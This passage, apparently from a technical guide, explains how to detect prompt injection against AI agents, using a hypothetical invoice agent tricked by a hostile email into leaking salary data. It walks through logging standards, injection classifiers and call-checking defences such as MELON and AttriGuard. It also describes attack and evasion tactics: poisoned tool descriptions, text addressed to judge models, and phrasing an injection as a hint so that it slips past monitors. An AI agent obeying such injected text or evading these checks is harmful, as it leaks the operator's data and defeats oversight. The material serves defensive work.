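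Without a common identifier, investigators fall back on matching events by account and time. Rozen's method links suspicious events that share an identity and occur in a plausible order. This works well if an agent handles one task at a time. But suppose Contoso's agent processes 60 invoices a minute and the mail service's clock could be up to five seconds fast or slow. About ten runs could have sent the suspicious message, and the account and server are the same for all of them. An investigator who picked the run closest in time might blame an honest supplier's invoice.

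A trace identifier is also too narrow when an injection takes effect in a later run. An agent might save a hostile instruction to its memory on Monday and follow it on Thursday, under a different trace. A conversation identifier helps only if both runs belong to the same conversation. The log therefore needs to include an identifier for the memory entry whenever the agent saves or reads that entry. Wang reports that the current OpenTelemetry conventions cover memory operations, so these records at least have a common place to go.

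Sometimes one side of the join has no record. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that a system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry points out. If the mail service logs a message from the agent's account but the agent's record has no matching call, someone may have stolen and used the credential, the agent may have bypassed the hook, or the hook may have failed. A detector should flag unmatched calls rather than discard them, because all of these possibilities deserve investigation.

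### What the logging standards include

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for fields in an agent's records. The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists additions in each recent version, including details of tool calls in version 1.38, MCP in 1.39 and document retrieval in 1.40. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository. Wang reports that they still had "Development" status after the move and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

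The conventions contain most of the fields a detector needs, but many important ones are optional. In the April 2026 text, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for recording the agent's name, identifier and version, and the conversation identifier, when they are available. Its companion, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recommends recording the tool's name and the call identifier. Tool arguments and results are "opt-in", which means the software should leave them out unless someone turns them on. So are the operator's instructions, the messages the model received and the query text of a knowledge search. The list of tool descriptions is also opt-in, and the conventions advise against recording it by default because it can be large.

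With the default settings, Contoso's log would show that the invoice agent searched the knowledge base and then sent an email. It would look the same if a supplier had made a legitimate request about payment terms. The team could use the log to support an actor label, but not a cause label, because the log wouldn't contain the hostile text.

The most useful optional field is the list of messages sent to the model. The conventions require these messages to be in the order the model received them, and the message format links each tool result to its call. An investigator can therefore see whether the hostile text entered the context before a suspicious call. The field for retrieved documents is less useful because the conventions don't require the documents' text. They say only that the field should include at least each document's identifier and relevance score. If someone edits a document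 after the attack, its identifier will lead to the new version.

Differences between versions can also break a detector. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under the conventions, software that already uses version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless someone selects the new one. A company may therefore have both names in its logs, and a rule that searches only for the new one will silently miss the older records. Companies can convert the names before storing the data. Honeycomb, which sells software for examining such records, describes this conversion using the coding agent Claude Code as an example. Claude Code already sets many of the standard fields, including the conversation identifier and tool name.

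The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products a common format for events, so that a team can search an agent's activity together with logins and firewall alerts. NHIMG's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework* explains that this is needed because records about service accounts, API keys, tokens and agents often come from different systems with incompatible field names. A common format makes the records easier to compare, but the team still has to join them.

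OCSF began to cover AI only recently, when version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a group of fields called `ai_operation`. AWS says they cover the model, token usage and the roles in an interaction. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, an unofficial copy of the schema, shows version 1.9.0 in development and describes the fields as also applying to retrieval systems and agent activities. A buyer should still ask where a product puts tool arguments and results, because a general AI field may not hold them.

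OWASP's sample records use OCSF's standard class for API activity, but put the tool arguments, agent version and reasoning in "unmapped", a section for data without a standard field. A security product that read only the standard fields would show that an AI agent had called a database, but not what the agent requested.

The samples also differ from one another. The standard operation field contains the general MCP command for calling a tool in one sample and the name of the particular tool in another. The correlation field identifies a single tool execution in one sample and a whole trace in another. A detection rule written for one sample could fail on another, even though both use OCSF.

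### Privacy, storage and logging that is off by default

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default for good reasons. Prompts and tool results can contain personal data and business secrets, they take up space, and the people who maintain a system may have no right to read its users' documents. Contoso's full log would contain suppliers' bank details and, after the attack, a second copy of the stolen finance text, which the company would have to protect as carefully as the original.

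A company can turn on logging and still lack the evidence a detector needs. Copilot in VS Code has one setting that exports records and another that adds prompts, tool arguments and tool results to them. With only the first turned on, the company gets model names, token counts and durations. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can also export activity records, according to OpenTelemetry. Before using such records, a security team should make a test call and check that the call's arguments appear in the log.

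Full logs grow quickly because the model receives the conversation again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, logging the full input every time stores *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to 210,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are new. Storing each message once and referring to it by an identifier avoids the repetition.

OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern keep the content in separate storage, with its own access controls, and put only a reference in the trace. Most analysts could then see that the invoice agent had sent an email, but only a few investigators could open the text. The April conventions did not yet set a common format for these references, so products may write them differently.

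Sampling, shortening and redacting traces can remove evidence of an attack. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If Contoso kept one in ten at random, it would lose the record of nine attacks in ten. OpenTelemetry advises that software uploading content to separate storage should do so whether or not the trace is sampled. Its conventions also let software shorten long messages, which could cut off an injection at the end of a document. Redaction that deletes every message containing an account number might delete the attack, whereas replacing the numbers with placeholders leaves the surrounding instructions readable.

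Wang advises companies to decide, before turning the feature on, which systems may record content, what to filter out, where to send it, how long to keep it and who may read it. A company could limit the burden by keeping full text only for runs in which an agent reads outside content and then sends something out. That would not help Contoso, since every run begins with outside mail and ends with a reply. The company could instead delete the full text after a few months and keep the identifiers, tool names and recipients for longer. It could also keep a fingerprint of each document, a short code computed from the text. If investigators later found a copy of a hostile invoice, they could use the code to find other agents that had read the same text, though an attacker could defeat the match by changing a single character.

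## Scanning the text that the agent reads

A company that records what its agent reads can also scan that text for injections, preferably before the model receives it. Contoso could scan the invoice email when it arrives, the finance policy when the agent retrieves it, and the description and results of every tool. The scanner is usually a small classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. Classifiers are popular because a company can add one without changing the agent or its model.

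### How a classifier scores a text

Software in front of the agent passes each new piece of text to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, the software may drop the text, stop the run, raise an alert or send the text to a slower second check. Most classifiers receive only the text, not the user's request or the agent's later calls, so a sentence gets the same score whether or not it fits the task.

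Many classifiers also read only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen public detectors as their documentation describes. Most cut off any text beyond their limit, so they would miss an injection at the end of a long contract.

It also matters which text a classifier scans. At Contoso the hostile email starts the run, so a classifier that scans only tool results would miss it. Tool descriptions are hard to classify because even a legitimate one is a set of instructions to the model. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports good results from classifiers trained on such descriptions, but found no single feature that marked a malicious one, so the classifier had to judge the description as a whole. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that two production guard models couldn't process a tool's structured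 definition at all.

PIGuard, a public classifier first released as InjecGuard, is a small language model trained to tell injections from harmless text. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from public datasets. Public data contained few injections in formats such as spreadsheets and log files, so they generated 435 more examples across 17 formats. A classifier trained this way learns whatever separates the two groups, which may be hostile intent or a word such as "ignore".

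Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Liu tested PIGuard on the results of simulated banking, travel and office tools. At the default threshold, it caught nearly three-quarters of the injected results but flagged 20% of the harmless ones. With the threshold high enough to flag only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. The scores of the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to work well, and one harmless message confirming a password change scored 1.00.

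### Using a second model

A company can instead ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. This is easy to set up, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared four wordings on the same indirect injections and harmless prompts. The lowest detection rate was 11%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and the highest was 93%, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%. The wording with the highest detection rate also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one test set, which would make it useless for an invoice mailbox. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) had one model argue that a prompt was an injection, another argue that it was harmless, and a third decide. This method raised fewer false alarms than a single model acting as judge but was generally worse at detecting injections.

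Known-answer detection replaces the question with a small test. The best-known version is DataSentinel, which Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, designed to work as follows:

1. The detector chooses a random secret key, such as seven letters.
2. It writes "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text:" and adds the text it wants to check.
3. It gives the result to a separate detection model, which has no tools.
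4. If the model's output contains the key, the detector treats the text as clean. If the key is missing, it assumes that something in the text diverted the model.

The detection model should repeat the key after reading an ordinary invoice, but Contoso's hostile email might cause it to write about finance data instead. An ordinary model resists some injections, however, and in those cases it still repeats the key, so the test misses the injection. DataSentinel therefore trains its detection model to be easier to hijack.

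The training is a game against a simulated attacker. Let *g* be the detection model, *f* the application's own model, *k* the key, *s* the test instruction and *t* the application's normal instruction. The loss ℓ measures how far a model's output is from a desired text. The attacker looks for a contaminated text *c* that maximises

−ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* + *c*)) − α·ℓ(*y*, *f*(*t* + *c*)),

where *y* is the output the attacker wants. The first term rises when the detection model repeats the key, which means the attack escapes detection. The second rises when the injection works on the application. Training then adjusts *g* to minimise

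−ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* + *c*)) + β·ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* + *x*)),

where *x* is a clean text. This makes the detection model more likely to lose the key when it reads contaminated text and to repeat it when it reads clean text. The weights α and β set the balance between the goals. In the main experiments both were 1, and the training alternated between attacker and detector for three rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven text tasks, including summarisation and spam detection. In the standard set-up, it flagged at most 1% of the clean texts for any task and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. The same method without the special training flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of attacks. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, while the application's model took about 15 seconds to do its task.

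DataSentinel performed poorly when the injected task was the same kind as the application's own. When both tasks were sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), an attacker who optimised the text against the detector evaded detection 87% of the time. Such an attacker can change the answer by altering the data, without adding an instruction. The earlier invoice example, with its false account number, poses a similar problem.

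These tests didn't use the results of agents' tools, and DataSentinel has done worse on some other inputs. *AlignSentinel* (2026), which shares authors with DataSentinel, reports extremely high false-alarm rates for it on direct prompts and failures on indirect injections in areas such as coding. A likely reason for the false alarms is that ordinary prompts contain many legitimate instructions, which can also divert a model trained to be easily diverted. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that DataSentinel flagged only 38.3% of attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, which it was not designed to catch. Attackers can also defeat known-answer detection by adapting to it, according to *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026).

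### Detection rates on tool results

Liu's evaluation is the most useful for this purpose because it tests detectors on what an agent's tools return. It uses three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu first replayed those calls without a language model, which gave results known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the calls and labelled any result that changed as injected. The third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code with and without attacks.

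The table gives some of the results. The first two columns of figures show false alarms on AgentDojo at the default threshold. The last three show how many attacks each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless texts in each benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
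|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

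PIGuard had the best score on BIPIA but came thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Its training data explains much of the difference. It included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks used for the BIPIA score. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool results containing an attack from its training data and 56% of those containing an unfamiliar one, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the format was new. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and it led both agent benchmarks even though its training data included none of their attacks.

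Two general-purpose models did moderately well as judges. They received the user's request and each tool result, and caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

False-alarm rates were more predictable than detection rates. Detectors that flagged many harmless results on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. But false-alarm rates on ordinary writing predicted those on the agent benchmarks poorly. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless results and 67% of τ-bench's.

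The detection rates are probably optimistic. All the attacks came from public benchmarks, so none was tailored to the detector, and Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts used to measure false alarms. The study also left out commercial detectors available only through an API. Contoso should therefore treat the ranking as a shortlist and test the candidates on its own recorded emails and tool results.

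### Harmless text that resembles an instruction

Li and Liu designed PIGuard to reduce false alarms. They noticed that classifiers flagged innocent questions, such as whether a programmer could ignore a warning, because injections often contain the word "ignore". To measure the problem, they built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words common in attacks. Meta's original Prompt Guard flagged 99% of them, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%.

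PIGuard flagged 13%. To reach that rate, Li and Liu ran the classifier on each token in its vocabulary separately. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

This removed much of the bias towards particular words, but PIGuard still flagged nearly a third of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. The password confirmation contained no suspicious instruction. Formatting caused part of the problem. When Liu removed the field names and left only the values, false alarms on one set of results fell from 20% to 6.7%, while detection stayed about the same. A company could make that change without retraining anything.

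Some newer models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Another model, Granite, flagged 1.8% of texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

Detectors still struggle with harmless text about security, which an agent that sorts security reports would read routinely. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on single prompts, including harmless prompts about security from public sources. A detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure combining missed attacks and false alarms, still flagged about a third of these harmless prompts. None of the detectors they trained could reach an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of these prompts, at any threshold. Adding harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written themselves,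 but helped far less with the public ones.

Technical documentation causes similar trouble because it is largely made up of commands. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly those with instruction-like language. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested scanners on software installation files. Rule-based scanners flagged too many legitimate files, while language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, missed most of the injections. The models are now old and had only a minimal prompt, but the task is still difficult because a file with instructions to download and run a program may be malicious or a normal installation guide.

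Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes, which are detectors that read the agent model's internal activations instead of the text. They compared each attack in AgentDojo with the same point in a run without the injection, and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. Across six open models, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean points and 98% of the harmless notices. The probes had partly learned how far the conversation had progressed and how attacks are formatted.

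Adding such matched harmless cases to the training data, and using a slightly different classifier, reduced those figures to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. In applications not covered by the training data, the figures were 82% and 80%. The same data also cut false alarms on harmless notices from 81% to 4% for a simple classifier that read only the text. Contoso could similarly train on both ordinary invoices and attacked copies of them, so that the injection is the main difference between the two.

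### Attempts and successful attacks

Even a correct alert shows only that the agent was exposed to hostile text. When Kale and Vishwanath tested one common style of attack, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 9–30% of runs. Counting alerts would therefore greatly overstate the number of successful attacks.

An attack can also succeed only in part. Contoso's agent might search for the sensitive text but never send it, or send it to the wrong address. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, separates partial progress from completion of the attacker's goal, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026). *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted as success, but 1.2% when the tool's arguments also had to match the attacker's goal. Contoso's agent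 uses its email tool for every invoice, so the first method would count nearly every harmless confirmation after a hostile email as a successful attack.

The absence of an alert is just as hard to interpret. If the agent sends out finance data and the text scanner raised no alert, the classifier may have failed to recognise an injection, or the injected text may have entered by a route that nobody scanned. The model may also have made a mistake without reading anything hostile.

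### Joining a text alert to the call

A text alert becomes much more useful when the team can compare it with what the agent did next. Suppose Contoso's classifier scans each invoice email and the alert carries the run's trace identifier:

| Alert on the email | Later calls in the run | What the team can conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The usual confirmation, with ordinary contents | Probably an attempt that failed, or a false alarm | Read the email and look for copies |
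| Yes | A search for sensitive text, then an email containing the results | An injection is the leading suspect | Contain the leak and compare the email with the calls |
| No | The same search and email | The cause is unknown | Contain the leak and examine everything the agent read |

In the second case, the alert points the investigator to a particular email, which may save hours of searching. If the hidden text names both the information that the agent then searched for and the mailbox that received it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If only the recipient matches, and it is the invoice's own return address, the evidence is weaker.

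This comparison is necessary because false alarms are common. PIGuard raised at least one false alarm in about 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, so a model's unrelated mistake would often coincide with a false injection alert.

Sometimes a scan raises its alert on a different day from the tool call. Microsoft describes another invoice agent that uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. Someone adds a hidden instruction to the service's tool description for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next request. An analyst later asks a routine question, and the agent sends the summary to the service as an extra parameter. The service is approved, the analyst is allowed to read the invoices, and each action looks normal on its own. A scan could have flagged the description when it changed, before the run began. To link that alert to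 the call, the team would need to have recorded which version of the description the agent read. They would then find that the extra parameter matched the hidden instruction.

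## Checking a tool call against the user's task

A detector can check a proposed tool call against the user's task instead of scanning text. One way is to give a second model the user's request and the call, and have it judge whether the call serves the request. Another is to rerun the agent's step with the user's task removed or the outside content altered, and see whether the agent still makes the call. Both checks happen before the call runs, so they can block it as well as raise an alert.

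### Asking a model to judge each call

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built an early judge of this kind. They reasoned that an injected instruction can look harmless, so a detector should ask whether a call helps the user instead of whether it is dangerous. Task Shield works in three steps:

1. A language model reads each user message and lists the instructions in it.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the model scores how much the call contributes to each instruction, from 0 to 1. A call that completes an instruction scores 1, and a reasonable intermediate step scores somewhere in between. An unnecessary call, or one with the wrong arguments, scores 0.
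3. Task Shield adds up the scores. If the total is 0, it blocks the call, reminds the agent what the user asked for and lets it try again.

If the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent addresses it to Bob, Task Shield scores the call 0. It also lists any instructions it finds in tool results and scores them the same way.

The intermediate scores are for vague requests. A user might ask the agent to share the project budget without saying where the file is. Searching recent files may not find it, but it is a sensible attempt and gets a medium score. Blocking only calls that score 0 is lenient, though. If the user gave ten instructions and the judge thinks an injected call helps slightly with one of them, the call goes through.

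Task Shield's results are dated, since they are from December 2024 and the main tests used GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. Jia and colleagues ran each case once and used attacks that weren't designed to defeat the judge. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

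An attacker can adapt by addressing the judge directly. Task Shield's judge sees the conversation history, including tool results, so an attacker could write in an invoice that a knowledge search is a required step in processing it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, one of Meta's open-source security tools, which reduces this risk by withholding tool results from its judge. The judge receives the user's goal and the agent's earlier reasoning, earlier calls and proposed action. The agent may still repeat the hostile text in its reasoning, so Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend scanning the judge's input with Prompt Guard 2, one of the classifiers in Liu's comparison.

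Under AlignmentCheck's prompt, the judge should flag an action only if it is clearly unrelated to the user's goal and has some effect. This helps with vague requests, but it also lets through a harmful call that is loosely related to the task.

In one recorded run, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send each of them feedback. The judge approved the visit to the first site in 0.86 seconds. The agent then tried to open a website the user hadn't mentioned, and the judge flagged it in 1.49 seconds. At those speeds, checking 20 calls one after another would add about 17 to 30 seconds.

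With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of the attacks in Meta's benchmark of 300 attacks and 300 harmless scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested it on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. Adding Prompt Guard 2 lowered the attack success rate to 1.8%. Because these were recordings, a false alarm ended the task, whereas a live agent might have recovered. Smaller judge models blocked so many legitimate actions that the agents lost much of their usefulness.

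### Rerunning the step without the user's task

If an injection has taken over the agent, its next call should depend mostly on the hostile text and hardly at all on the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by running the same agent a second time at each step. The second run keeps the tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, roughly "summarise this content and follow any instructions in it". If the agent makes the same call in both runs, the user's request probably wasn't the reason for it, so MELON stops the run.

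The two runs may make the injected call at different times. The real agent might finish the user's task first, while the agent in the rerun has no other task and follows the injection immediately. MELON therefore saves every call from the reruns and compares each new call in the real run with all of them.

It also has to recognise calls that differ only in wording. MELON converts each call into a vector φ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of a real call *c* and a saved call *h* as

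sim(*c*, *h*) = φ(*c*)·φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|).

A similarity above 0.8 counts as a match. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, because the message text can vary between runs. For payments, it compares the recipient and the amount.

This comparison also distinguishes failed attacks from successful ones. If the rerun follows an injection but the real agent ignores it, the calls don't match and MELON raises no alert.

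With GPT-4o as the agent, MELON reduced the average attack success rate over four styles of attack from 16.1% to 0.2%. But the agent completed fewer tasks, falling from 80.4% to 68.0% of harmless tasks and from 69.1% to 58.8% of tasks under attack. MELON also roughly doubles the cost of calling the model.

It raised false alarms on nine harmless tasks, a rate of 9.3%. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine alerts were justified because the users had told the agent to follow outside instructions that nobody had checked. One of those users had only asked the agent to pay a bill, which contained a request for a bank transfer. A company whose agent regularly pays bills would count that alert as a false alarm.

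In 73% of 66 attacks that MELON missed, the attacker wanted the agent to write something, such as advice to buy an expensive product, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the real agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted, but the rerun fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. In the rest, the agent made up information or called tools that didn't exist.

The proof behind the word "provable" in the paper's title covers an extended version of the defence, which averages many reruns with different neutral requests. If harmless steps have an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the false-alarm rate with *n* reruns is at most exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²). With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the bound is about 0.03%. Few companies would pay for a hundred reruns of every step. The bound also requires the reruns' errors to be independent, which is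 doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time.

### How AttriGuard tests for outside influence

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) reverses MELON's approach by keeping the user's task and weakening the outside content. The agent should then still make the calls that the user's task requires, but not those that came from an injected command.

Their model of the agent is simple. Before step *t*, its context is

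*H*ₜ = (*T*, *A*₁…*A*ₜ₋₁, *O*₁…*O*ₜ₋₁),

where *T* is the user's task, each *A* is an earlier action and each *O* contains the results that tools returned. The model chooses the next action from this context, and the action may include several calls. The attacker can write anything into the tool results but can't change the user's task, the operator's instructions or the model.

Now imagine a second context, *H*⁰, in which the tool results still supply facts but can't steer the agent. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the agent makes call *c* in the real context, and *p*⁰(*c*) the probability in the imaginary one. The control effect of the outside content on that call is

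CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*⁰(*c*).

Suppose an injected search has a probability of 0.90 in the real context but only 0.01 in the imaginary one. Its control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. A confirmation email with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 has a control effect of about 0.06. The outside content explains the search but has almost no effect on the decision to send the email.

A company can't calculate this directly, for two reasons. Removing exactly the sentences that led to a call would require knowing in advance which sentences they were. AttriGuard therefore uses one altered context for every call and tries to weaken commands in general. He and colleagues measure the overall effect of the outside content by how far it shifts the distribution of possible next calls, written KL(*P* ‖ *P*⁰), but they don't calculate this while the agent runs either. Commercial models also rarely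 reveal the probabilities of whole calls, so AttriGuard reruns the step once and checks whether the call survives:

1. The agent proposes one or more calls, and AttriGuard holds them.
2. Another model rewrites any new tool results. It turns code-like structures into ordinary prose and commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also removes claims that one action is necessary for another.
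3. AttriGuard runs the agent again with the same task and the same past actions, but with the rewritten tool results.
4. If the rerun doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it uses the same tool with the same arguments, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call is still consistent with the user's task and the calls in the rerun.
5. A blocked call returns an empty result and a warning to the agent, which then carries on with its work.

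Several of these choices deal with random variation. An agent may word an email differently each time, so AttriGuard doesn't require identical arguments. When He and colleagues removed the judge and required an exact match, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.6% to 64.7%. Reusing the real run's past actions keeps small differences from accumulating. AttriGuard also tells the agent to make all independent calls in the same step, so that a legitimate call doesn't fail the test just because it comes one step later.

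The real agent keeps working from the original tool results, because the rewritten ones might leave out a detail it needs for a later call. A version that worked from the rewritten results completed only 61.8% of harmless tasks.

### What AttriGuard's experiments found

He et al. tested AttriGuard with four agent models on AgentDojo. The table compares AttriGuard with MELON on two of those models. The results are averages over four fixed attacks, except the times, which are averages under one of those attacks.

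| Agent model and measure | No defence | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Attack success rate | 16.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 57.6% | 54.4% | 67.4% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 42.7% | 34.7% | 52.3% |
| Time per task | 11 s | 17 s | 32 s |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | |
| Attack success rate | 15.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 59.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
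| Tasks completed under attack | 47.7% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| Time per task | 14 s | 29 s | 41 s |

AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task. With Llama, it also doubled the number of tokens the agent read, from 22,770 to 45,419. The increase was small with Gemini, but only because the undefended agent had used extra tokens on the attacker's tasks. These counts exclude tokens used by the model that rewrites the tool results, so the total would be higher.

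Gemini's improvement on harmless tasks is odd, since a check that only blocks calls shouldn't help an agent complete more of them. The added instruction to make independent calls together may have helped, or some of the difference may be chance. MELON's result with Llama is also much worse than the 1.3% that Zhu and colleagues reported for the same model, although the two papers used partly different attacks.

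The zero attack success rates for AttriGuard probably overstate its protection. He et al. removed 62 of the 944 attack cases because they fell outside the defence's stated scope, including cases where the user had handed the decision to untrusted content. The rewriting prompt also tells the model to delete anything the text presents as a message from someone to the AI assistant. The two strongest attacks in the test open with almost exactly this kind of message, supposedly from the user to the model. When AttriGuard only converted code-like structures and skipped the second rewrite, one of these attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a deletion rule that happens to fit the test.

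The adaptive attacks are a better guide. An automated attacker received a description of the defence, feedback on which calls it blocked, and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Against AttriGuard with its stricter rewriting, the attacker succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. Against MELON with Gemini, it succeeded in 50. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced five more successes against MELON and none against AttriGuard.

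The attacker also tried to influence the rewriting model, for example by insisting that nobody should modify the text. A judge that reads tool results faces the same danger. None of the attempts on the rewriting model worked, perhaps because it receives little other text and has only one narrow task.

All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker dropped the command and only mentioned that more information was available there. An agent looking for information might reasonably follow such a hint, so the visit survived the rerun. In the AlignmentCheck example, the judge flagged a visit to the same website, but that attack used a blunt command. The example doesn't show whether the judge would have flagged a visit prompted by the hint.

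AttriGuard did much worse on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the average attack success rate ranged from 17.0% to 51.6% depending on the agent model. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. That is plausible, but they don't report the rate without those cases, so it is unclear how many of the successful attacks this explains.

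Long tasks are also more likely to be blocked by mistake, because every legitimate call has to pass the test. If each call had a 1% chance of wrongly failing, a task with 18 calls would have about a 17% chance of at least one wrongful block. Some of AgentDojo's travel tasks need that many calls, and Llama's completion rate on harmless travel tasks fell by roughly 20%. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it. That would work for an assistant with a user present, but Contoso's invoice agent runs without one.

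### The invoice attack under each method

Contoso has to give the detector the operator's standing instruction as the task and mark the incoming email as outside content. If its software passes the email on as a user message instead, all four methods can fail:

- Task Shield adds the attacker's instructions to the list of things the user wants.
- AlignmentCheck treats the hostile email as the user's goal.
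- MELON removes the email from the rerun along with the rest of the request, so the rerun never makes the harmful search and there is nothing to match.
- AttriGuard leaves the email unaltered in the rerun, so the harmful search survives.

Now suppose Contoso labels everything correctly. The task is to process invoices, confirm receipt and answer basic finance questions. The email tells the agent to search for confidential salary data and send the results to an outside mailbox, and the agent proposes the search.

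A judge should flag it, because salary data has nothing to do with processing an invoice or answering a supplier's question. Misuse would be harder to detect if the attacker asked for something closer to the agent's job, such as the largest early-payment discount that Contoso is willing to accept. The task includes questions about payment terms, so AlignmentCheck's judge might not flag that search.

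MELON would rerun the agent with the email but without Contoso's task. The agent would probably follow the email and make the same search, so MELON would raise an alert. AttriGuard would rewrite the email to say that the text mentions a search for salary data. The agent should then process the invoice by updating the record and sending a confirmation, without searching, so AttriGuard would block the search.

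If the email also contained a genuine question about payment terms, AttriGuard's rerun might search the knowledge base for the answer. Both runs would then use the same tool, and the judge would have to compare the search terms. Attacks that resemble the agent's normal work are therefore difficult for AttriGuard to detect too.

It is just as important to test an honest invoice, such as one where the supplier writes, "Please reply to confirm receipt." The reply serves Contoso's task, so a judge should allow it. AttriGuard should allow it too, because the operator's instruction calls for a confirmation whatever the email says. In MELON's rerun, however, the agent would follow the supplier's request and write to the same address, and the match would cause a false alarm. Contoso might get one for every supplier who asks for a reply.

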